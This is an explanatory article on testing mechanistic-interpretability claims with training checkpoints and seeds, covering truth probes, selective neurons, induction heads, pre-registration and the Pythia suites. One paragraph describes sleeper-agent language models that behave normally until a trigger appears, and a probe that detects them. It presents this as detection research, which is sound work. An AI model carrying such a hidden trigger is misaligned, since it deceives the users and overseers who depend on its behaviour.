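# Testing mechanistic predictions about neural networks with training checkpoints and random seeds

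## What checkpoints and seeds can show that a finished model cannot

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work on the inside. Researchers look for structures in a trained network, such as a neuron that responds to one kind of image or a direction in the network's activations that encodes a concept, and use them to explain what the network does. Most of this work examines a single finished model. But such an explanation usually also implies when the structure should appear during training, what it should depend on, and whether it should appear again if someone retrains the same network. Researchers can check those implications by saving copies of a network while it trains and by repeating the run from a different random start.

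### From gradient descent to a probe direction

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At each training step the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and the loss measures how wrong those predictions are. For a language model the loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The gradient is the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to every weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the weights a little the other way:

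θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for the weights after t steps, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update.

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one training step. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, mainly the initial weights θ(0) and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a different network, usually with a similar final loss.

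Current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. A linear probe is a classifier trained on these vectors. It computes w·h + b, where h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and position, and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. The vector w is called the probe direction.

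Suppose a researcher collects a few thousand short statements, half of them true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Japan"). She runs each through a language model, records the activation h at the last token, and fits a probe to predict whether the statement is true. The probe classifies 95% of new statements correctly, so she has found a direction that separates true statements from false ones. This doesn't by itself show that the model represents truth.

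### What the probe leaves open

She has shown that truth, or something that correlates with it in her statements, can be read from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts this as a proper use of probes, but not as grounds for concluding that the model uses the property. It also warns against concluding that a property is absent because a probe for it did badly.

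A direction that accurately separates a model's activations may not be one the model uses. For example, a "sleeper agent" is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the mean activation on prompts where the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, subtracted the mean on prompts where it answers "no", and used the direction of the difference as a detector. It distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) They attributed this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The direction is therefore useful for detection, but its accuracy is poor evidence that the model uses it, and the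 same may be true of the truth direction.

The probe also does not explain why the direction is there. "Paris" and "France" occur together far more often than "Paris" and "Japan", so the direction might track familiar word pairs rather than truth. The researcher also cannot tell from one network whether another seed would have given the same result. Without any checkpoints, she can add the direction to the activations, and if the model's answers change, the finished model is at least sensitive to it. She would have to study training to learn how the direction formed and whether it had to.

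### Along one run, and between runs

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to study training: following one run step by step, or varying the conditions across runs.

Along one run, the researcher fits her probe at every checkpoint and plots its accuracy against the training step. The useful checkpoint that takes the least compute is step 0, where the weights are still random. If the probe already works there, training did not create what it detects. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which other tools also gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks, including sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into a larger set of candidate features) and saliency maps (pictures of which inputs mattered). Later checkpoints show the order of events. If the model answers factual questions well at step 10,000 and the truth direction appears only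 at step 50,000, the direction cannot explain how that ability first arose. The reverse order is weaker evidence, because many things change early in training and most are unrelated to the ability. Interfering with the formation itself gives stronger evidence. Biderman and colleagues describe how Chen and colleagues saw syntactic structure form inside language models shortly before a jump in grammatical ability, then manipulated when the structure formed to see whether the ability depended on it.

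Comparing runs with different seeds separates the effects of the data and architecture from the accidents of a single run. If all ten of ten seeds produce a truth direction in the middle layers, the researcher can make a claim about this kind of model, but if only three do, her claim covers just those three networks. She must also decide what counts as the same result. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers usually make this choice without noticing when they average over seeds, which treats the details of each seed as noise. They cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes while the particular components involved kept changing. In that case, a statement about neuron 347 in layer 8 may be accurate for one checkpoint but is too specific to describe the mechanism across checkpoints.

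Few groups can afford to train language models repeatedly to compare checkpoints and seeds, so much of the work uses released model suites, such as Pythia, that include training checkpoints. Two well-studied structures illustrate how these comparisons can affect an explanation.

### Selective neurons

Networks that classify images contain neurons that respond mostly to one class. They look like the ideal interpretable part: here is the neuron for goldfish. The usual measure is a selectivity index,

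SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its mean on all the others. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Ablation means switching a neuron off and measuring the damage. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) summarises early results in which ablating most single neurons hardly affected accuracy, and a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to how much its loss mattered. Even when damage was measured on the worst-hit class instead of overall accuracy, its correlation with selectivity was only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

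Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, thought ablation too weak a test in either direction. Several neurons may carry the same information, so that removing one does little. And removing a neuron from a network that trained with it present cannot reveal whether the network needed to learn it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeats this second complaint. Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened in training. They added a term to the loss,

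loss = classification loss − α × (mean selectivity),

so that a negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive one rewards them, and they trained 20 seeds for each setting. In ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on the Tiny ImageNet pictures, less selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2%. In ResNet20 on another image set, CIFAR10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 at no cost, and almost to zero for a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy everywhere. Biderman and colleagues summarise this work as showing that selective neurons damage performance, which is rather stronger than the numbers. "Mostly unnecessary, sometimes mildly harmful" is closer.

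To investigate why networks learn class-selective neurons, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity after every epoch (one pass through the data) in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch. In the early and intermediate layers, it then fell within a few epochs to a lower level and stayed there. Ablating the selective neurons in those layers did more harm in the first epochs than later, although one of the three blocks of layers barely showed this trend. Ablating random neurons did more harm than ablating selective ones at every epoch.

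The training intervention is better evidence. Networks trained with a strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) from the start ended clearly worse. When the same penalty began at epoch 1 or in any of the next few epochs, they did almost as well as unpenalised networks. These runs differ only in whether the penalty covers the opening epochs, so selectivity matters at the very beginning and hardly at all afterwards. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons of a finished network are vestigial, left over from a period in which they helped. They call that early role "essential", which needs some qualification. At α = −1 the penalty made little difference whenever it began, and networks released from a strong penalty after a few epochs slowly recovered. In the last block of layers, selective neurons stayed important throughout training. The study covers only one family of networks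 and one dataset.

Probing the finished network would not have revealed that history. A truth direction could have a similar history, and a researcher who tested it only at the last checkpoint would find that a probe could decode it but the network didn't use it, and would not know why it was there.

### Induction heads

The second structure, the induction head, has fared better. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that moves information between token positions, and an induction head is one that continues repeated patterns. If the text contained A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. It normally needs another head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position.

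Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict better when it has more preceding text. They measured this ability as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, and tracked it while training 34 transformers. In models with at least two layers, the gain from context rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed over the same period. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-part circuit, showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

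Induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, but Olsson and colleagues note that the two may share a cause. The model may be learning to combine its layers at that point, which would enable induction heads and much else. For the large models they also had only about 15 checkpoints, too few for the shared timing to be strong evidence. So they changed the architecture. An attention head finds positions by comparing its query with a vector at each position, called the key. They let each head blend the key of a token with that of the token before it, which makes an induction head possible within one layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. If induction heads are one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the original time. One-layer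 models did acquire in-context learning, and in deeper models the whole improvement came earlier. Ablation in small models also suggested that induction heads drive in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational.

Later work supported the link but narrowed its scope. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) again found, in small transformers, that a sudden drop in loss coincided with the formation of induction circuits. It also found first-layer heads that helped lower the loss early in training but contributed almost nothing by the end.

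Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that in-context learning can emerge and then fade as training continues. They trained small transformers on sequences of labelled images, where the network could either copy the answer from the context or memorise which label belongs to which image. To see which it was doing, they tested it on sequences with reshuffled labels, where only copying works. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell back, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak; most of the new runs went to 50 million. Because a network's mechanism can change in this way, any claim about it should state when in training the checkpoint was taken. The result is weak evidence about how often language models lose in-context learning, since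 the setting was a toy one with two seeds per experiment, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) also narrowed the role attributed to induction heads, by comparing them with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. The study ablated each kind in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, sparing heads that ranked high on both. Accuracy on few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives ten worked examples, depended mainly on function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Induction heads mattered more for the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, in all but the smallest models, though the gap shrank as model size increased. Much of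 the apparent conflict arose because "in-context learning" referred both to the ability measured by few-shot accuracy and to the one measured by the loss difference.

Checkpoints of seven Pythia models added a connection between the two kinds. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and many of the latter had started out as induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same order in models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, so timing alone would have given them the credit that ablation of the finished models took away. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone, but they did not block them during training to find out. (Biderman and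 colleagues cite this paper for the claim that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights, which is not what its experiments tested.)

The evidence on the original measure has since grown stronger. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes suppressing and boosting the formation of induction heads during training. A close variant of the loss-difference score fell when their formation was suppressed and rose when it was boosted.

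### The argument for studying training

Biderman and colleagues use both histories to argue that AI research has fallen into the film-maker's habit of "fixing it in post", where researchers train a model, find a fault and patch it. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures but not the model. In a science of AI, they argue, researchers would ask why the behaviour developed. They propose to judge progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties from its training set-up, then redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Scaling laws already predict the final loss from model size and computing budget. Such predictions are rare for most other properties, though Biderman and colleagues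 cite a hypothesis about memorisation in the Pythia models that failed at first and later held up.

Biderman and colleagues accept that engineering has worked well without theory, but argue that a fix found at one scale offers limited guidance at the next, and that nobody can foresee where it will fail. They argue that neither the complexity of networks nor the randomness of training rules out a theory, since scaling laws exist and thermodynamics and genetics deal well with random processes. They also argue that automated research could not make human understanding unnecessary, because it would replace one black box with another.

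The objection from safety is harder to answer, because models are already in use and people working to prevent harm cannot wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary and want to supplement them. They also blame recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) directly on the habit of patching, but they give little evidence for this. Nobody has yet used a better understanding of training to produce a model that cannot be jailbroken.

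An interpretability researcher can leave that dispute open. If her explanation of a truth direction implies something about when or why it formed, she can check that without a general theory. She should worry instead about the order in which she works. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers analyse the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to the saved checkpoints. Someone who already knows how the run ended can easily choose a measure that agrees with it.

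## Turning a proposed mechanism into a prediction that can fail

A researcher can avoid choosing a measure to suit the outcome by writing down her prediction before she looks at the checkpoints. To do that, she first has to turn her explanation into a claim that could be wrong. "This direction represents truth" is too vague, because no particular observation would count against it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about a mechanism needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure, and that many current interpretations don't meet these requirements.

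### Five forms of prediction

Most predictions about training take one of five forms.

| Form | Example for the truth direction |
|---|---|
| Order | The model learns which country Paris is in before the truth direction appears. |
| Onset | The truth direction appears by step 20,000. |
| Alignment | The truth direction points the way the gradient pushes activations when "true" is the right answer. |
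| Dose | More false statements in the training text make the direction appear earlier. |
| Covariation between seeds | In seeds where the direction forms earlier, a false sentence also starts to lower the model's confidence earlier. |

The mechanism has to supply the reason for the prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn to mark truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then put less weight on the usual answer in the next. They trained small transformers on sequences containing two facts. With probability ρ both facts were correct, and otherwise both were random. When there are many possible facts, knowing which kind of sequence it is lowers the loss on the second fact by

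H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This saving is largest at ρ = 0.5 and falls to about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999. The mechanism therefore implies that the direction should form later when falsehoods are rarer, because there is less to gain. Ravfogel and colleagues found that it did. The mechanism also implies that the direction should form after the facts are memorised, since a network cannot recognise a wrong fact before it has memorised the right one. At ρ = 0.99 the networks memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

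The mathematics of a simplified network with fixed attention also implied that a truth direction would form even if every training statement was true (ρ = 1), but no direction appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights. They had noticed that the simplified network, once it could learn where to attend, soon attended only to the current token and no longer used the earlier statement. All of these results come from small networks trained on artificial or templated text, so the order and the dose effect are still only predictions for large language models.

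### Deriving an alignment prediction

Predictions about order and onset are easy to state but also fairly easy to satisfy, because so much changes early in training. An alignment prediction is harder to satisfy because it specifies a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researcher can derive that direction from the loss.

Suppose she asks the model, "Paris is in Japan. True or false?" The last weight matrix, the unembedding or readout, holds one vector w for each token in the vocabulary. The model's score for a token, its logit, is w·h, where h is the last-layer activation. Call the token "true" a and the token "false" b. The margin between them is

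s = w_a·h − w_b·h = (w_a − w_b)·h.

If these are the only two options, the model gives a the probability

e^(w_a·h) / (e^(w_a·h) + e^(w_b·h)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) = σ(s).

Let y = +1 when "true" is the right answer and y = −1 when "false" is. The right answer then has probability σ(ys), and the loss is −log σ(ys) = log(1 + exp(−ys)). Its derivative with respect to the margin is −yσ(−ys), and the derivative of the margin with respect to h is w_a − w_b. By the chain rule,

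∇_h L = −yσ(−ys)(w_a − w_b).

Gradient descent therefore pushes h along w_a − w_b for true statements and the opposite way for false ones. The push is scaled by σ(−ys), the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer, so it is strong where the model is wrong and weakens as the model improves. At a margin of 2 in favour of "true", this factor is 0.12 for a true statement and 0.88 for a false one.

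Training changes weights, though, and h only moves as a result. Suppose the last weights that write to h form a matrix W, so that h = Wx for some input x. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the activation of example i by

Δh_i = η Σ_j (x_i·x_j) y_j σ(−y_j s_j)(w_a − w_b).

Every term lies along w_a − w_b. Updates to earlier layers also change x, which can move h in other directions, so the alignment will be imperfect. If the model answers through the truth direction, that direction should still come to point largely along w_a − w_b.

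If the truth direction v is the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones, then v·(w_a − w_b) equals the average margin on true statements minus the average margin on false ones. The alignment must therefore be positive for any model that leans more towards "true" on average when the statement is true, so the researcher has to predict its size as well as its sign. A cosine of 0.3 means that 9% of the squared length of v lies along w_a − w_b. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. A later section covers the statistical tests.

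### When the assumptions fail

A researcher who overlooks an assumption may test something that her mechanism does not imply. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem about when two training runs disagree on the distances between inputs. Shi and colleagues predicted that certain networks would also disagree about which inputs were nearest neighbours, but at the larger of two training sizes the networks agreed in all 96 pairs of runs. Shi and colleagues later noted that the theorem had never covered neighbours, so the failed prediction is little evidence against the theorem.

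The derivation above assumed that nothing comes between h and the readout. Most transformers normalise h first. A common version divides h by the root mean square r of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned scale g. The gradient with respect to the unnormalised h then points along

(1/r)[u′ − (u′·ĥ)ĥ],

where u′ is w_a − w_b with each entry multiplied by its scale, and ĥ is h divided by its length. The target loses its component along h and so differs from prompt to prompt. The simplest remedy is to record h after normalisation, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, do for the same margin. This choice can decide whether there is a direction to test at all. In the one-layer networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, a linear probe could separate true from false only after normalisation.

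At an earlier layer, the gradient passes back through all the later layers, so w_a − w_b is no longer the right target. The researcher has to compute the gradient itself, which may vary greatly between prompts. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, computed it at a middle layer of Pythia models, using prompts that paired names with tasks and then asked for one name's task. They measured how well the main gradient directions aligned with the mean activations for each task. Over seven checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the alignment showed no detectable trend (rank correlation 0.43, p = 0.35). With seven points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result leaves the prediction undecided. A related measure comparing probes fell significantly at 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters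 but not at 6.9 billion, where the estimate had the opposite sign.

With a full vocabulary instead of two options, the push is w_a − Σ p_v w_v on a true statement and w_b − Σ p_v w_v on a false one, where p_v is the probability of token v. Early in training most of the probability is on other tokens, so the gradient mainly makes both answers more likely. But if the model does not yet distinguish the two kinds of statement, the sums are equal, and subtracting one push from the other leaves w_a − w_b. The researcher should therefore look at the difference between the two classes' gradients rather than at single gradients. If the model spreads its answer over "true", "yes" and "correct", she also has to include those tokens.

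The derivation also treats w_a and w_b as fixed, but training changes them. The gradient with respect to w_a is −yσ(−ys)h, and for w_b it has the opposite sign, so w_a − w_b moves towards the activations of true statements and away from those of false ones. Alignment can therefore grow because the readout turns towards an existing truth direction. He et al. separate changes in the readout from changes in the activations by decoding a fixed activation with the readout from another checkpoint. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" under its own readout, but the final readout favours "are" for the same activation. He et al. found that the readout of Pythia models reorganised 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. A researcher who sees alignment jump in that window should compare the early truth direction with the final readout before attributing the jump to a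 change in the direction.

### Finding where two accounts differ

Predicting only that a measure will rise during training is a poor test because a rise fits almost any account. On the same seven checkpoints where Ravulapalli and Chadha found no trend in alignment, the accuracy of their ordinary probe rose at every step. A researcher who had predicted only a rise in accuracy would have reported a success. She also needs to name a rival account and an observation for which the two accounts predict different results.

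One way to test a proposed mechanism against a rival explanation is to train a control that has everything the rival requires but lacks what the proposed mechanism requires. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, tested whether a network that predicts fluid flow organises its activations around physical quantities. The rival explanation was that the training method produces this organisation whether or not the data obey physics. Modgil trained the same kind of network on artificial dynamics that conserve none of the relevant quantities, and another on single frames, with no motion to predict. Three of the quantities, including enstrophy (how strongly the fluid swirls), could be read more accurately from the network trained on artificial dynamics than from the one trained on real flow. Without these controls, the gains over an untrained network would have looked like evidence that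 physics in the data produced the organisation.

A researcher can also hold fixed whatever the rival explanation relies on. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, asked whether a language model's activations contain information about a path it doesn't choose. A decoder could get the answer by elimination from the chosen path, so Sion built pairs of worlds in which the choice and the activations for the remaining candidates were identical, but a different candidate's path continued. Other rules in the prompt also differed, so the design excludes only decoders that use nothing but the choice and those activations. Such a decoder must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right in at most half of them. The measured accuracy was 0.521 (p = 0.18), which gives no sign that the activations held any further information about the unchosen path.

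The truth direction may instead reflect how familiar the word pair is. A false statement can contain a familiar pair, as in "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and a true statement about an obscure place can contain an unfamiliar one. To separate truth from familiarity, the researcher can collect equal numbers of statements for each of the four combinations. She then computes a truth direction v, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar statements, and a familiarity direction f, averaged over true and false ones. v should align with w_a − w_b more closely than f does if the model answers based on truth, and less closely if it answers based on familiarity.

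In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, the model memorises facts and starts to mark truth at different times in training, which counts against the idea that the truth direction is simply memorisation. But each subject's true attribute is also its most frequent one in their data, so the experiments cannot separate truth from familiarity.

### Fixing the decision rule

The researcher now has a contrast to test, but she can still choose among many layers, checkpoints and thresholds, and some combination will probably support her prediction. She therefore fixes all these choices before running the test. The following rule is one example, where u is w_a − w_b. Its numbers are illustrative, and in practice she would take them from a pilot on another seed.

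| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Prediction | By step 20,000, the truth direction aligns with u more closely than the familiarity direction does. |
| Measure | D = cos(v, u) − cos(f, u), with a 95% interval from resampling the statements |
| Layer and position | After the final normalisation, at the last token of the question |
| Checkpoints | Step 20,000 decides; eleven other listed steps only describe the path. |
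| Threshold and smallest effect of interest | D = 0.10 |
| Exclusions | Prompts over 30 tokens; checkpoints whose weights duplicate another step's |
| Support | The whole interval lies above 0.10. |
| Refutation | The whole interval lies below 0.10. |
| Undecided | The interval includes 0.10. |
| Unusable | Either direction classifies under 80% of new statements correctly, or the two answers together receive under half the probability. |

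Specifying the smallest effect of interest makes it possible to refute the prediction. Without it, a small D is "not significant" whether its interval is wide or narrow, although only a narrow interval rules out an effect large enough to matter. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) describes a study of football players whose investigators realised only afterwards that finding no difference from other people would also be interesting, so they had to choose a margin for "no difference" post hoc.

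Shi and colleagues set a rule with a similar middle band. They called agreement between training runs reliable if the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of agreeing pairs exceeded 0.9, and unreliable if the upper bound fell below 0.8. With 96 pairs, agreement was reliable if at least 92 agreed, unreliable if at most 69 did, and inconclusive otherwise. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) likewise reports a gain of 6.4 points as "UNCLEAR" because it fell short of the preset threshold of 8.25.

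An unusable test differs from an undecided one in that more data of the same kind would not make it usable. A result from a weak probe, for example, should not count as a refutation. Shi and colleagues set a similar condition, which they called a guard, for a test between two accounts of how fast a similarity score falls as the evaluation set grows. The two accounts' predicted slopes had to differ by a median of at least 0.113. The median difference was 0.092, so they labelled the result "uninformative". In simulations recorded in advance, the test had returned that label 84 to 88% of the time when the score was near its eventual level, so a different design might have used the data better.

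A researcher should also check that each test can both pass and fail. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a small transformer, arguing that a claim that misses a threshold cannot then be quietly replaced by a weaker one. Within a single seed, however, three of the four tests passed automatically, because one measured a quantity that was zero by construction and the other two compared a quantity with itself. The only real test missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. Modgil had the opposite problem. One criterion required an untrained network to score below 0.8, but the untrained network scored 0.948 for the energy of the fluid, so no trained network could have passed.

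The chance level needs the same check. Sion first planned to count pairs of worlds in which the decoder was right both times, and expected 25% by luck. Simulations showed that guesses that tend to differ within a pair can reach 50%, so Sion changed the measure before collecting the data.

A prediction that involves several measures also needs a rule for combining them. Modgil required improvement on at least three of five quantities, including the share of the area dominated by rotation, so that a stronger signal alone would not count as evidence of learned geometry. The network improved on three quantities but not on the required one, and under the plan this failure alone made the verdict "not supported". Another rule set in advance discounted one of the three gains because it fell below the threshold once the activations were averaged over small shifts of the input. The rule should also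 cover an effect opposite to the predicted one. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found such a geometric effect in a Gemma language model. The threshold for an effect large enough to matter was already set, which makes it harder to suspect that someone chose the analysis because its result was surprising.

### What a dated file proves

Pre-registration means recording the prediction, measure and decision rule before seeing the data that will test the prediction. The simplest record is a file in a version-control system such as Git, often with a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. If anyone later changes a character, the hash no longer matches. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the hash of its plan and the time it was frozen, to the second, but acknowledges that only its own private repository records that time. Readers can check that a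 copy of the plan matches the hash, but not when it was written, because a researcher can set the date of a Git commit to any time.

A third-party registry, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, supplies a date that she cannot change. A public entry also prevents her from writing ten plans and showing only the one that worked. Publishing the hash somewhere with an independent date would establish the time too, but it would not reveal the other nine plans. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) distinguishes third-party registration from the internal timestamps on its own hypotheses, which outsiders cannot audit.

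Neither kind of record proves that she had not already seen the answer. This is a particular problem with training checkpoints, because anyone can download a public model suite and run the probe the day before registering. Data created after registration, such as a new training run, give the best protection. If she can't get new data, she can make it harder to look early by accident. Modgil's software kept the test sets of the later two studies closed until the plan was committed and unmodified, and the hashes of all scored checkpoints were on record by then. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a command that would not start an experiment unless the protocol matched the committed version exactly. These checks mainly help honest researchers keep to their plans, since whoever wrote the software can remove them.

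Even a local log can help readers decide how much confidence a comparison deserves if it includes unflattering details. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, discloses that the exact form of its main comparison was fixed five minutes before the first results entered the repository.

### Labels for planned and unplanned analyses

No plan anticipates everything, and a researcher who finds something unexpected at step 3,000 should report it. She has to label it so that readers do not mistake it for a test. Shi and colleagues provide a well-documented example in the protocol appendix of their study, which compares the internal representations of dozens of models. They call an experiment preregistered if they recorded its predictions, settings and decision rules before running it. Their other labels are narrower:

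- "Frozen before scoring" applies to a prediction about new models that they computed from each model separately, before calculating any score that compared models.
- "Exploratory" applies to an analysis with no decision rule fixed in advance, or one that its own plan calls exploratory.
- "Post hoc" applies when they formulated the statement after seeing the result that it concerns.

They present exploratory and post hoc analyses as descriptions of what they measured, not as tests. When a clear trend misses a preregistered threshold, they report both the failed test and the size of the trend. A table lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including predictions they never tested. It also includes a verdict that was "false as worded", because the rule returned "genuine global loss" for a trend that had not been lost. A researcher can avoid this problem by giving verdicts plain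 names such as "D above 0.10".

Other studies use the same words differently. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, an exploratory analysis does have a decision rule, which was written into the code before the data were available but not formally frozen. That study also has a label for post hoc analyses whose interpretation rule was set before the result was known. Modgil divides confirmatory results into those that decide the verdict, those that have a rule but do not count toward the verdict, and those that the plan only required to be reported. Papers therefore have to define their labels, and readers have to check the definitions before comparing papers.

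The labels are only as reliable as the records behind them. Shi and colleagues wrote an automatic check to confirm that predictions came before scores, but for one family of models it inspected an unused directory. For that family, the evidence for this order is file creation times from their own machine.

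## Choosing a model suite and checking its checkpoints

The suite a researcher can use depends on her prediction. To test an order or an onset, she needs closely spaced checkpoints from the right part of training. A dose prediction also requires knowing what text the model had been trained on by each checkpoint, and a prediction about covariation between seeds requires several runs that differ only in their seed. If she wants to resume a run on altered data, she needs the optimizer state as well as the weights. Most developers train language models with Adam, which scales each weight update using running averages of past gradients, and a weights-only file doesn't include those averages.

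### The public suites

The research group EleutherAI built Pythia for studies of this kind. *Pythia* (2023) describes eight model sizes, each trained once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a deduplicated copy. Within each version of the data, all sizes were trained on the same batches in the same order, and EleutherAI provides tools that rebuild the batch for any step. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens. The deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it began a second pass near step 99,000. If a measure changes around that step, repeated text is one possible reason.

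| Suite | Sizes | Runs | Checkpoints per run | Data order and optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B; 14M and 31M added later | One per size and version of the Pile | 154: step 0, powers of two from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps | Order public; optimizer state partly public |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 9 new seeds per size, and 6 special runs at 160M | The same 154 | Order public for each seed; check for optimizer state |
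| Parc | 130M to 169M, in three architectures | 6 seeds per architecture | 73 over 4,000 steps | Same order across architectures; check for optimizer state |
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base, 110M | 25 seeds | 28, for five of the seeds | Check the release |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | One main run per size | Every 1,000 steps to step 36,000 in the 1B model's early-training release | Data public; check for order and optimizer state |
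| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | One main run per size | Several stages, including fine-tuning | Data public; check for order and optimizer state |

PolyPythias is the obvious choice for comparing seeds. According to EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, the suite adds 45 runs to the original ones, changing the initial weights and the data order together. In six further runs at 160M, three change only the data order and three change only the initial weights. Researchers can therefore test which of the two changed the timing of an onset, but only at that size.

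*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) introduced Parc, a suite of models trained on web text with three architectures: a Pythia-style transformer, Mamba and RWKV. For a given seed, all three are trained on the same sequences at the same steps, so differences between them are due to the architecture and its initial weights. Each run lasts only 4,000 steps of 524,288 tokens. This comes to 2.1 billion tokens, which Pythia models are trained on in their first 1,000 steps. Parc has 73 checkpoints over this stretch, compared with 12 for Pythia. Parc is therefore well suited to studying early events, but it can't test a prediction that a truth direction appears by step 20,000.

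MultiBERTs has the most seeds, but BERT models fill in masked words instead of predicting the next token, so a prediction derived from next-token loss must be rederived for them. OLMo 3 suits questions about what happens after the main training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, compares a probe direction across OLMo 3's base model, two stages of fine-tuning and the final "Think" model.

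The optimizer state matters most for interventions. In one experiment, *Pythia* resumed training four models, originally trained on deduplicated data, from a point 7% before the end of training. It used the same text but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, and bias on a targeted benchmark fell. Anyone repeating this should first check that they can continue the original run. Pythia Paths, an independent guide to the suite, reports that EleutherAI's repositories in the training software's own format now include many optimizer files, but with inconsistent names and coverage. The guide recommends replaying a single step and comparing the loss and weights with the original before claiming an exact continuation.

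### How far apart checkpoints should be

Suppose a measure first passes its threshold at the checkpoint for step t₂, and the previous checkpoint was at step t₁. If the measure crosses the threshold only once, it did so after t₁ and no later than t₂. We therefore know the onset only to within that interval, and if two measures have onsets in the same interval, we can't tell which came first.

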